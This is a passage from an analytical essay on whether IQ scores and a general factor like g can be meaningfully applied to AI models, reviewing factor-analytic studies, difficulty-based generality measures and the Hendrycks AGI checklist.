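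Computing power corresponds to a cause of g rather than to g itself, because a general factor summarizes test scores, whereas a developer knows how much computing went into a model before anyone tests it. Kearns sees a problem with factor studies of AI, because researchers hope to measure a capability but the dominant factor they find is largely a proxy for the number of parameters. He adds that nothing like the scaling laws exists in human populations. The problem matters less if the aim is only to predict how a model will do on other tasks, because a score that reflects size is still a good predictor if size affects those tasks too. For commercial models such as GPT-4, whose training compute is secret, the score may be the best available clue to size.

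The same reader also thought the picture of narrow machines was becoming outdated. It had been sensible five years earlier, when giving a system another ability usually meant building another component. Since then, the impressive advances had come from foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then use for many purposes. These large models had improved mainly through larger networks and more training data. The reader was impressed that Voyager, the Minecraft program, could play so well using a system trained to predict text, with a little extra software and no proper sight. The reader expected that later models that could also handle images would be able to program football-playing robots and get a decent football quotient.

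This reply works for language models, but it does not answer the critic's question about the self-driving car. A car's control system is not a larger or smaller version of GPT-3, so a factor that comes from scaling one kind of design gives no reason to expect a single score to rank both.

### One ability, or many that developers improve together

A strong general factor might also have a cause other than a general ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, a model has many separate abilities and each takes its own work to improve, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both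 worlds, but in the contingent world they would be correlated because they all depend on the developer's budget.

Epoch AI's data also contain a second, much smaller pattern, called "Claudiness". Some models, most clearly versions of Anthropic's Claude, do unusually well at operating a computer and unusually badly at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic has concentrated on models that write software, and this did not make Claude exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI takes the pattern as only slight evidence for the contingent world, because it is barely distinguishable from noise. The large sums that developers spend on training material for particular industries may be better evidence, although training on one industry's tasks might also help with others.

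The difference affects what people can infer from a high score. In the deep world, a high score is a reason to expect good performance even on tasks that no developer has thought about, whereas in the contingent world this applies only to the kinds of task that developers have worked on. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark, one that the models were not trained on, and checking whether scores on it follow general capability. This is hard because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell which benchmarks would be unusual.

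### A rank among models is not a rank among people

Even in the deep world, a general factor among AI models would only let us compare one model with another. If we use the five invented models as a norming sample, model D has an IQ of 108 for arithmetic, 104 for translation and 107 for programming, so it is consistently slightly above average. Now suppose that people average 80 in arithmetic and 30 in translation, with a standard deviation of 10 in each. On human norms, model D has an IQ of 67 for arithmetic and 121 for translation. The correlation between tasks among models does not reduce the gap between these two scores, and a combined IQ would depend on how much weight the test gave to each task.

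Most researchers who report a general factor claim only that it ranks AI models. Epoch AI combines benchmark scores into one index for comparing models released years apart, and describes a value on the index, on its own, as "an abstract number". Ruan and colleagues use their measure to predict how other models will perform. On Krakauer's scale, the weakest model in the sample (Llama 2 70B Chat) scores 0 and the strongest (o1-preview) scores 100, so GPT-4's score of 58 contains no information about people. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, declined to call their factor "artificial general intelligence", because that would require good performance on spatial as well as verbal tests. The reader who proposed computing power as the counterpart of g was also talking about differences between AI systems.

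The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains that a rough measure can be enough to show which of two AI systems is more capable, but that measuring how fast AI is improving requires a scale on which equal steps represent equal amounts of capability. The essay finds the same problem in human testing.

Alexander does compare machines with people, but only roughly. He expects that a large enough network with enough training data will be "smarter than humans in a lot of different ways", so many that the gap will resemble the one between humans and chimps. He doesn't expect it to be ahead in every way, since humans aren't ahead of chimps in every way either. Such a comparison can be sound without human norms, because a system that does better at nearly everything comes out ahead however one weights the tasks. It can't show which is smarter when the machine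 does better at some tasks and worse at others, which is how he describes Einstein and Beethoven. Giving a chatbot an IQ of 120 is a much more precise claim than Alexander's, because it assigns the chatbot an exact rank among people.

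## The view that machines need measures that do not depend on a human population

A third group of researchers would not score machines on the IQ scale. They agree with the sceptics that we learn little from a machine's rank among people, but they still want to measure what it can do. Some would replace the human norming sample with the difficulty of the tasks, others with a sample of AI models or a fixed list of abilities.

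### A student project with an average IQ

In February 2011 Douglas Detterman, a psychologist at the journal *Intelligence*, challenged Watson, the IBM program that had recently won the television quiz Jeopardy!, to take an IQ test. He and his colleagues would put together a new battery of intelligence tests and calculate the program's IQ. He doubted that anyone would accept soon. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that a program had already scored above the human average of 100 on some standard IQ tests in 2003. An undergraduate had written its roughly 960 lines of code in a quarter of a semester's work.

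The program could handle only two kinds of question. In one, a letter or number is missing from a series, and the program tried patterns such as a constant step (7, 10, 13, 16) or a constant ratio (3, 6, 12, 24). In the other, the same prefix or suffix has to complete several words, and the program looked the words up in a list of 25,143. For every other kind of question, its makers gave it the score expected from random guessing.

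Nobody thought this program was intelligent. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo expected that picking questions it couldn't answer would lead to an endless race, like the one over CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots. A CAPTCHA separates people from current machines, and its makers have to replace it once machines can solve it. Reading distorted letters takes hardly any thought, so it is a poor test of intelligence. A test made of questions chosen because machines fail them would also be a poor test of intelligence.

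They also saw a deeper problem, which is that machines have no natural population, and so no average, because programmers can give a machine any behaviour that a computer can produce. Psychologists call a question difficult when few people get it right, but its difficulty for machines depends on which machines we count. Loadings also depend on that choice, because they come from correlations across a population.

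If we used the human loadings instead, we would expect unintelligent machines to do well only on tests with low loadings on g. Arithmetic fits this, but completing a series does not, because it has a high loading and a 960-line program can do it. Reading distorted text presumably has a very low loading, yet the machines of 2012 struggled with it. These examples are good evidence that human loadings do not apply to machines, at least not to the programs of that time.

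Dowe and Hernández-Orallo accepted IQ tests for people and thought them a better guide for AI than chess. For an unknown machine, however, they wanted a universal test, valid for humans, animals and machines, with questions whose difficulty doesn't depend on who answers them. Hernández-Orallo had helped build a forerunner, the C-test, in the 1990s. Its questions are series to complete, and the difficulty of each is roughly the number of instructions in the shortest program that generates the series. The test's makers considered series with a difficulty below 7 trivial and those above 14 very hard. People's scores on the C-test correlated strongly with their results on some IQ tests.

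But the 960-line program did slightly better than people on the C-test too. Defining difficulty mathematically removes the need for a norming sample, but it doesn't stop a narrow program from getting a high score. Preventing that also requires measuring how broadly the program succeeds.

### Capability and generality for one agent alone

*AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) distinguishes IQ scores from g scores. An IQ score is the result on a particular set of tasks, so it depends on which tasks the test contains. A g score estimates where someone stands on the factor behind the correlations between results on different tasks, and depends less on the choice of tasks. If a test maker adds 50 vocabulary questions, people with large vocabularies will get higher totals, but the estimates of g should change less.

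Neither kind of score suits a machine, because the average depends on who chose the tasks and the factor score requires a population.

Hernández-Orallo found several faults in judging a single machine's generality by how little its results vary across tasks. An agent (a person, animal or machine) that scores 6, 6, 4 and 6 on four tasks has four times the variance of one that scores 3, 3, 2 and 3, although each score is simply twice as high. If the tasks are pass or fail, every agent that passes half of them has the same variance, whichever half it passes. An agent that fails every task has no variance, so it would count as perfectly general.

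In 2021 he and several colleagues proposed a measure that takes difficulty into account. An agent attempts tasks of many difficulties, and ψ(h) is the share of the tasks of difficulty h that it solves. Plotting this share against difficulty gives a curve, which for most people starts high and falls as the tasks get harder. The agent's capability is the area under the curve:

capability Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

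Capability has the same unit as difficulty. An agent that solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond it has a capability of 5.

Generality describes how close the curve comes to such a sharp drop. We first need H, the average difficulty of the tasks that the agent solves:

H = (1/Ψ) ∫ h ψ(h) dh

For the agent with the sharp drop at 5, H is 2.5, exactly half its capability. If an agent has the same capability but fails some easy tasks and solves some harder ones, H is larger. The spread measures this excess, and generality is its inverse:

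spread S = √(Ψ × (2H − Ψ))

generality Γ = 1/S

With a sharp drop, the spread is 0 and generality is infinite.

Suppose two agents attempt tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10 and solve these shares of them:

| Difficulty | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 to 6 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 to 10 | 0% | 50% |

A's capability is 4 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 5, and B's is 10 × 0.5 = 5, so both would get 50 percent on an exam with equally many tasks at every difficulty. But the tasks A solves have an average difficulty of 2.6, while those B solves average 5. A's spread is √(5 × (5.2 − 5)) = 1 and B's is √(5 × (10 − 5)) = 5, so A's generality is 1 and B's is 0.2.

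B might be a program that solves every number puzzle and no word puzzle. If we know A's capability and generality, we can be fairly sure that it will solve an easy task we haven't tried, but we can't be sure of this with B, however easy the task. The language models that wrote verse but miscounted letters had the same kind of weakness, which would lower their generality if the chosen scale rates counting letters as easier than writing verse.

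None of these calculations used another agent's results. Adding a thousand copies of B to a sample would change the sample's averages and correlations and make A look unusual, but A's capability and generality would stay the same.

The spread depends on the scale of difficulty, so the researchers also use a normalised generality that runs from −1 to 1. An agent whose success drops sharply as difficulty rises gets 1, one that does equally well at every difficulty (like B) gets 0, and one that solves only the hardest tasks gets −1.

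### Results for people, animals and programs

The researchers gave 23 mazes of varying difficulty to 496 people, whose normalised generality averaged 0.31. About 13 percent of them were below 0, meaning they tended to fail on the easier mazes. In a factor analysis of the same results, no factor explained more than 12.3 percent of the variance, so none was dominant. Some individuals were still very general, which shows that a person can be general in this sense in a population without a strong general factor.

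On letter series like those in the C-test, 48 people averaged 0.45. The researchers compared them with 12 computer programs, two of which were built around arithmetic progressions. These two programs had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series of the type they were made for but failed simple series of other types. The measure shows the weakness that the 960-line program's IQ score did not show.

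In a task with distorted pictures, humans had the highest capability and generality, ahead of macaques and six neural networks. Humans and macaques did consistently well on the easiest pictures, but none of the networks did. Ten rats that had to remember up to 72 smells were not very general, because their success depended little on how many they had to remember.

The researchers concluded that humans tended to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time. They didn't test any large language models, so the finding doesn't apply to today's chatbots.

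They also had 419 programs sort iris flowers into species, and which program ranked as most capable depended on how they defined difficulty. A neural network ranked first when difficulty meant how many of the ten most similar flowers belonged to a different species, but a much simpler linear method ranked first when it meant the number of steps a decision tree needed to classify the flower. The measure doesn't need a norming sample, but someone still has to define difficulty. For some data, including results from chess and video games, the researchers had to work out difficulty from how other players had done, so the measure again depended on a population.

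Measured capability also depends on the choice of tasks. Agent B solved half the tasks at each difficulty because half of them were number puzzles. If nine in ten had been number puzzles, its capability would have been 9. Hernández-Orallo describes a theoretical answer, which is to treat all possible solutions of a given difficulty as equally likely. This can work for puzzles that a computer can generate, but it is hard to see how anyone would apply it to writing a history essay or calming an angry customer.

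### Many goals in many environments

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that no choice of tasks and weights could be the correct one. For them, a system is generally intelligent if it can use information to reach many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment. There are very many possible goals and environments, and no uniquely right way to divide them up or weight them. One formula might put a system's intelligence at 3.56, but another, about equally plausible, would give a very different number.

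Suppose a chatbot scores 90 for writing and 30 for understanding everyday scenes, while a person scores 60 and 70. With equal weights, the person leads 65 to 60. If writing counts double, the chatbot leads 70 to 63. We could use a formula that penalises serious weaknesses more heavily, but someone would have to decide how heavily.

The usual solution is to take human abilities as the standard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why the standard shouldn't be apes, which presumably have general intelligence too. They call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence". AI systems have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. Calling a system "strange" means only that it is unlike us and doesn't imply that it is less intelligent. They warn that people who look only for humanlike abilities may overlook a highly intelligent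 system with a different pattern.

This is a strong argument against a single precise number for intelligence, but it is weaker when someone has a particular purpose. For example, a hospital that wants a system to handle its records can weight the score on each task by how often its staff do that task. The total will help the hospital choose a system, though it won't measure intelligence in general.

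Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose evaluating generality instead of intelligence. They find three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI: that we want systems that are good at many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence, and that intelligence is a real property behind the results. In their view, evaluation needs only the first. They illustrate this with three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains the robot on all three sports and succeeds. The second concentrates on handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single quantity of "athletic intelligence" and finds none that satisfies the conflicting demands of the three sports. But the story assumes the third engineer's failure, and good balance might well help a robot in all three sports.

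They first define generality as average performance over a chosen distribution of tasks, so it depends on the tasks, as an IQ score does. They recognise that an average cannot tell apart agents like A and B, so they add a measure of spread, which they credit to the 2021 proposal. However, they print a different formula, which measures how widely an agent's successes scatter around their own average difficulty. By this formula, an agent that solved every task from difficulty 0 to 10 would have a spread of 9.1, while agent B, which solves only half of them, would have 6.5 and so count as more general. The 2021 formula gives spreads of 0 and 5, which sensibly ranks B as less general.

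Giving up the idea of an underlying ability also makes it harder to predict performance on unfamiliar tasks. Dhar and colleagues show that averaging over n independent tasks reduces the error of an estimate by a factor of about √n, so 100 tasks give an estimate about ten times as precise as one task. But this applies only if future tasks come from the same distribution as the tested ones. For unfamiliar tasks, we would still need a reason to think that performance correlates with performance on the tested tasks.

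### Tests made for AI systems

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that people should not take a language model's score on a human test as evidence of a human trait such as intelligence or personality. They give the example of a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot had died. A human test's loadings were estimated from human data and may not hold for models, and the trait may not exist in a model or may take a different form. They say that before comparing human and model scores, researchers have to establish measurement invariance, meaning that the test relates to the trait in the same way in both groups.

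Sühr and colleagues also explain why a humanlike result can be weak evidence. Personality questionnaires often ask people to rate their agreement with statements from 1 to 5, and reverse the scoring for some of the statements. Suppose half are reversed and a model answers 4 to everything. It gets 4 on the ordinary statements and 2 on the reversed ones, so its average is 3, close to that of a typical person. Sühr and colleagues therefore want tests that a model without the trait would be likely to fail. For a new "intelligence" benchmark, they do not consider correlation with older benchmarks enough, since computing power could explain that too.

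As an example of the harm, they mention reports of language models passing the American bar exam, which they think encourage misplaced trust. They also mention three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases an AI system had made up. The lawyers clearly trusted the system too much, but the example doesn't show that exam results were the reason.

Sühr and colleagues would start by finding out how models' behaviour differs. Researchers would then define traits that capture these differences, write questions for them, try the questions on a sample of models and check whether the scores predict what the models do elsewhere. They could also run experiments that psychologists can't, such as giving a model the same question with the answers in a different order or controlling what it learned in training.

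This replaces the human population with a population of models, which Dowe and Hernández-Orallo thought did not exist. Sühr and colleagues treat defining one as an open problem. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were variants of a few originals, and new models appear so fast that a sample may soon be out of date. Sühr and colleagues say the field will need methods that work without a population if researchers can't define a suitable one. Until then, they see nothing wrong with using benchmarks to rank models, as long as nobody treats the ranking as a measure of intelligence.

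### A checklist of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) keeps the categories of human testing but does not calculate an IQ. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is at least as versatile and as skilled at mental tasks as a well-educated adult. To make this definition specific, it uses the CHC model of human abilities, which many IQ tests follow. Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped to develop the model, co-wrote the paper.

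The checklist has ten abilities worth 10 points each:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each ability is divided into parts, which are each worth a set number of points. In reasoning, for instance, induction is worth 4 points, deduction 2, understanding what other people think 2, planning 1 and adapting to an unstated rule 1. Assessors give an AI system tasks for each part, award points for what it can do and add them up. A system that scores 100 counts as an AGI. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored 57, with no points for storing long-term memories. The set of questions is not fixed, so assessors can add better tasks as they become available.

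The calculation behind a score of 57 uses no human mean or standard deviation, so the score is not a rank. If people got better at reasoning puzzles, the system would keep its 57 points unless the assessors raised the standard for a well-educated adult. The checklist also avoids the mistake in the robot-arm example, because assessors test a system's memory instead of inferring it from how well the system reasons.

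The human population still affects the result in less visible ways, starting with the categories. Psychologists arrived at the CHC model by studying how people's test scores differ. An ability that all healthy adults had to the same degree would not show up in such studies, yet a machine might lack it. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo similarly wrote that regular IQ tests leave out some elements of intelligence that nearly all humans share. Hendrycks and colleagues partly compensate for this by testing common sense and giving 4 points for not making up facts. But assessors can try only a few tasks for each ability, so they have to assume that a system that can do these can also do the others in the same category. There is good evidence that people who do well on some of these tasks tend to do well on the others, but assessors need to check whether this is also true of AI systems.

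The weights are also a choice. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces McGrew's earlier list of 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six of these because they are physical or sensory. McGrew lists storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, but the checklist splits it in two, so it counts for 20 points. If it counted as one ability and all nine abilities had equal weight, GPT-5's score would rise from 57 to 61.

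Other choices make a bigger difference to the score. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from the CHC model, but its formula gives half the weight to sensing and movement. A system with full marks on the other four abilities and zero on sensing and movement would get only half the maximum score.

Adding up the points can also let great strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90 percent for speed and zero for storing memories still earns 9 points from the two together, and doubts that a system that can't retain anything new is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes the same objection to averaging. Multiplying the ten scores instead would give any system with a single zero an overall score of zero, which seems too harsh for one that can do nearly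 everything else.

Using an established model limits how far anyone can adjust the checklist to get the result they want. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the categories come from earlier psychology, so nobody can quietly drop one after seeing how a system performs. The paper also notes that adapting the tests, setting the weights and deciding who certifies the result are separate choices made for AI, and that whoever makes them should disclose them.

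The checklist therefore needs no norming sample, but it still depends on humans through its choice of items, its weights and its standard for a pass. A human standard is what we need if we want to know whether an AI system can do what an educated adult can do, so the objection about apes has little force there. The objection stands if we want to know how intelligent the system is in some sense that doesn't favour humans. For either purpose, the ten separate scores are more useful than the total, because two systems could both have 57 points when one is mediocre at everything and the other is excellent at most things but unable to remember yesterday's conversation.

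## Do AI systems show a general factor, and is it the human one?

A total score, such as GPT-5's 57 points on the checklist, leaves out less if models that do well on one part usually do well on the rest. Researchers have tested this by applying Spearman's method to AI models instead of pupils.

These studies found mostly positive correlations, and most report one large factor. It is less clear how much of that factor comes from the choice of models and tests, and whether it is related to g.

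### From "g" to "artificial general ability"

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public collection of language tests. Scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.56. Using a procedure that weighs fit against simplicity, the researchers identified three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Together these explained 82 percent of the variance. However, the three-factor model fitted badly, scoring 0.70 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.90, and 29 language models are very few for 27 tasks. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, grouped the tasks similarly.

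Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the abilities of language models and concluded that these abilities are "not monolithic". The factors were correlated, however, so there could still be a general factor. Comprehension correlated 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, and reasoning correlated 0.22 with language modelling. If we treat the three factors like three tests, comprehension's squared loading on a general factor is the product of its two correlations divided by the third, which is almost exactly 1. In these models, then, a general factor would be practically the same thing as comprehension. This result is uncertain, because with so few models the true value of the 0.22 correlation could be anything from slightly below zero to about 0.5.

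The effect of instruction tuning (extra training in following instructions) is harder to reconcile with a single ability. Models that had received it tended to be better at reasoning (correlation 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50).

Later in 2023, Ilić (2023) reported in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* that he had found g in language models. He used all 1,232 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models. He started with 60 tests and removed those on which too many models did no better than guessing, which left 22. The average correlation between tests was 0.84, and one factor explained 85 percent of the variance. He found the same two figures for another 88 models on ten tests of language understanding. He also drew random pairs of ten-test batteries with no tests in common, and models' factor scores on the two batteries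 correlated 0.99.

This stability is less impressive because nearly all of the 22 tests were subjects from a single benchmark, MMLU, which consists of four-option exam questions. Marketing and virology are different subjects, but a model answers questions on both by choosing one of four options. The 0.99 shows that any ten of these tests rank the models alike, but not whether a different kind of task would rank them the same way. Ilić had also expected a hierarchy like the human one, with narrower factors below the general one, but did not find it.

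In the journal version of the work, Ilić and co-author Gilles Gignac kept only 591 of the 3,862 models then available, because near-identical models on the leaderboard could have inflated the correlations. They also replaced the earlier tests with 12 meant to represent four broad abilities from the CHC model: reasoning, specialist knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. The average correlation was now 0.73, and the general factor explained 65.6 percent of the variance, down from 85 percent in the earlier version. We can't tell how much of that fall came from removing near-copies, because the tests and the statistical model had also changed.

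The published article also uses a new name, "artificial general ability", and leaves open whether this is intelligence or achievement. An intelligence test is supposed to pose new problems, but a language model may have learned from a lot of similar material, so high scores might show expertise rather than intelligence.

The models' correlations are higher than those between human tests, which average 0.45 to 0.50, but measurement error accounts for roughly half of the gap. Human subtests are short, and people get tired and lose concentration, so the subtests' reliability (the correlation expected between two equivalent versions of a test) is perhaps 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. The models' tests had a median reliability of 0.97. Dividing each correlation by the reliability of the tests estimates what it would be without error. This gives 0.56 to 0.67 for people and about 0.75 for the models.

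### Newer models

The finding also holds in other data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor explained 75 percent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. The researchers regard this as a shortcoming of the benchmarks, since ten tests that rank models in much the same way give little more information than one.

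Krakauer asked whether the general factor changes over time. He used a table of 39 models, released from 2019 to 2025, and 14 benchmarks, with 58 percent of the scores missing. He found that the first component, which is closely related to a general factor, explained 92 percent of the variance at first and 64 percent later, but the later figure comes from only four models. If four models had completely unrelated scores on four benchmarks, the first component would still explain roughly 60 percent of the variance on average, because so few models allow only a few components. The 64 percent is therefore compatible with almost any underlying structure, and Krakauer himself says that the data cannot confirm a second factor.

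The percentage also depends on how many tests there are. If k tests all correlate r with each other, the first component explains

share of variance = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With r = 0.5, about the human value, this share is 62.5 percent for four tests but 52.5 percent for twenty. Even if the fall to 64 percent is real, the factor in AI systems would still be about as strong as the one in people.

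Other results in the same paper suggest that G is more stable than the title, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, implies. When Krakauer added models one at a time in order of release, the first component of the four benchmarks always explained more than 90 percent of the variance, ending at 93 percent. The relative weights of the four benchmarks also hardly changed.

Krakauer also argues that specialised abilities lie beneath the general factor. After he subtracted the first component from the scores on five benchmarks, most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But with five benchmarks, the subtraction alone forces the average to about −0.25. The benchmarks had nearly equal weights, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to about zero, and a model above zero on one benchmark must be below zero on others. The correlations that stayed positive,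 between competition mathematics and graduate-level science and between school arithmetic and short programming tasks, are more informative and may reflect two narrower abilities.

### Putting size into the model

To test his view that the general factor is largely a proxy for size, Kearns combined factor analysis with scaling laws. In an ordinary factor model, abilities explain test scores and nothing explains the abilities. Kearns let size influence the abilities first:

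capability = w × log(number of parameters) + the model's own deviation

The capability then determines the score through an S-shaped curve:

expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a × (capability − b)))

Here c is the score from guessing, b is the difficulty of the test, and a is how steeply scores rise as capability increases. On a test with four options per question, c is 0.25, and a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 62.5 percent. Kearns used five capabilities, so the capability in the curve is a sum of all five, weighted by the test's loadings.

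Kearns used 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language and reasoning puzzles. An ordinary five-factor model gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 percent of the variance the tasks shared. In the combined model, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent. Kearns concluded that the dominant factor was an illusion created by size.

His own comparison suggests that the S-shaped curve, rather than the inclusion of size, broke up the dominant factor. A version with the curve but without size gave almost the same three figures, 41, 37 and 14 percent. The ordinary model fits straight lines, which work badly when easy tests level off near 100 percent and hard ones stay near the guessing rate, and this misfit can affect the factors it produces. The general factor may still be present. Scores on all three remaining factors rise with size, so the factors probably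 correlate with one another, as Burnell and colleagues' three did.

Kearns also tested how well capabilities estimated from 18 tasks predict scores on a 19th. He did this for each task in turn, using the weaker 80 percent of models to learn how the capabilities relate to the hidden task, then predicting the scores of the strongest 20 percent. The average squared error was 1.156 for his method, 1.473 for the method of Ruan and colleagues, which uses weighted totals of the scores, and 3.561 for a prediction from size alone. His method did better than theirs on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the overall difference could easily be chance. Both methods predicted much better than size alone, which they should not do if the abilities behind the scores were only a stand-in for size. Size also explained less than half of the differences between models on the dominant factor.

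### One number for each model

A similar curve underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's measure for comparing models that took different benchmarks. It gives each model a single number C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

With a slope of 1, a model whose C equals D should get 50 percent. A model one unit better should get 73 percent, and a model two units better should get 88 percent. Epoch AI estimates every C, D and slope together. A model from 2023 and one from 2025 may have no benchmark in common, but the index can still compare them through other models tested on benchmarks from both sets.

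This is a one-factor model with a curve in place of a straight line. It assumes that two AI systems with the same C will get the same scores on every benchmark, apart from chance. The index therefore can't show that there is only one dimension, although badly wrong predictions could show that there are more. The pattern Epoch AI calls "Claudiness" is a small departure from the model's predictions.

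The units are set by convention. Adding 10 to every C and every D changes no predictions, so Epoch AI has to fix the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The calculation uses no human results, even though the numbers look like IQs.

Choosing the reference values does not settle whether equal steps on the index are equal amounts of capability. Take three models with C = 0, 1 and 2. We could record E = e^C for each of them instead, which gives 1, 2.7 and 7.4, and rewrite the formula as

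expected score = E^a / (E^a + F^a), where F = e^D

Every predicted score stays the same, but the second step is now 2.7 times as large as the first, so we can't use benchmark results to decide which version is right. A claim that AI improved twice as much this year as last therefore depends on which version of the formula we choose, which is the objection in the essay on capability having no good y-axis.

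### Who is in the sample

Human factor studies sample people from a population that exists independently of the research, while studies of language models usually sample whatever models people have uploaded. The leaderboard that Kearns used listed 4,576 models but only 64 architectures, and many of the models were fine-tuned copies, meaning existing models that someone had trained a little further.

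Near-copies of existing models can by themselves create a correlation between tests. Suppose four original models score 40 and 40, 40 and 60, 60 and 40, and 60 and 60 on two tests. The tests are uncorrelated across these models. If users then publish nine near-copies of the first model and nine of the last, the correlation among the resulting 22 models is 0.82. If users had copied the other two models instead, it would be −0.82. Copies also make a small sample look large, so the result seems far more certain than it is. The correlation of 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found after discarding most of their models is therefore better evidence than the 0.84 in the first version.

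Removing copies does not help when weak and strong models are in the same sample, which raises the correlations just as adding 80-year-olds does in a fitness study. Here are invented scores for four older and four newer models:

| | Law | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Older models | 30 | 30 |
| | 30 | 50 |
| | 50 | 30 |
| | 50 | 50 |
| Newer models | 50 | 50 |
| | 50 | 70 |
| | 70 | 50 |
| | 70 | 70 |

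Among the older models, a score in law says nothing about the score in programming, and the same is true of the newer ones. Across all eight, the correlation is 0.5. Knowing that a model is good at law makes it more likely that the model is new, and new models are better at programming. If the two groups are of equal size and differ by the same amount on both tests, the correlation is

r = d² / (d² + s²)

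where d is half the gap between the groups' averages and s is the standard deviation within each group. To get 0.73 in this way, the averages would have to be 3.3 standard deviations apart.

Such a split seems to have affected Ilić and Gignac's data. They report kurtosis, a measure of the shape of a distribution, which is −1.2 when scores are spread evenly and can be lower when they pile up at both ends. On their two history tests and three knowledge tests, it was about −1.5 to −1.6. This suggests that the models formed two clusters, one that could answer such questions and one that was mostly guessing. These five tests have an average correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.64 for the five mathematics tests, where the scores were less divided. Most of the mathematics tests were also short and therefore less reliable, so the split is probably not the only reason for the difference.

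Psychologists face the same problem with children, because a ten-year-old knows more words than a six-year-old and is also better at arithmetic. They therefore compare children of the same age. Models have no exact equivalent of age, but release date and size come close. Release date accounted for between 47 and 72 percent of the variance on each of Krakauer's five benchmarks. The first component explained 90 percent of the variance before he removed this trend and 77 percent of the remaining variance afterward. The correlations in Kearns's data also shrank but did not disappear when he removed the effect of size. The general factor therefore remains after either correction, though neither researcher removed both effects at once.

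Pooling raises the correlations, but selective release may lower them. Kearns points out that companies may release only models that did well in their own tests. If the sample lacks models that are poor at everything, the correlations will be lower than among all the models developers have trained.

### Overlapping tests and Shalizi's simulation

Tests can also correlate because they contain similar questions. Three of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests used questions from the same part of MMLU, elementary mathematics. In two others, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the model has to choose a sensible way to complete a text, and scores on the two correlated 0.95. To get an acceptable fit, Ilić and Gignac had to let three pairs of similar tests correlate for reasons other than the general factor. They admit that the narrow range of tests may have inflated the factor, but note that even the verbal subtests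 of the Wechsler scales, a standard set of IQ tests, correlate only 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

The overlap can also lie in the abilities that the tests use. In Shalizi's simulation, thousands of unrelated abilities produced a single factor because each test drew on many of them. As in Thomson's model, the correlation between two tests depends on the share of abilities they have in common, so tests that each draw on a random share p of a large pool will correlate at about p. If each test drew on 73 percent of the pool, the average correlation of 0.73 between tests of language models could arise without any general ability. Overlap that large is plausible for written tests, because each one requires a model to parse English, keep track of what the words refer to, recall facts, ignore irrelevant details and answer in the right form, and a model might be good at some of these and bad at others.

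Dalliard, the blogger who replied to Shalizi, defended the human correlations against the charge that test makers select for them. A similar defence works for AI, up to a point. The 27 tasks in Burnell and colleagues' study came from a benchmark meant to cover many uses of language, and they still correlated. Ilić and Gignac did drop some questions that failed to correlate positively with the rest of their test, but this makes each test more consistent without forcing it to correlate with the others. The correlations between benchmarks are therefore real. However, Dalliard's evidence does not rebut Shalizi's simulation, because Shalizi did not select the tests in it and only let them overlap.

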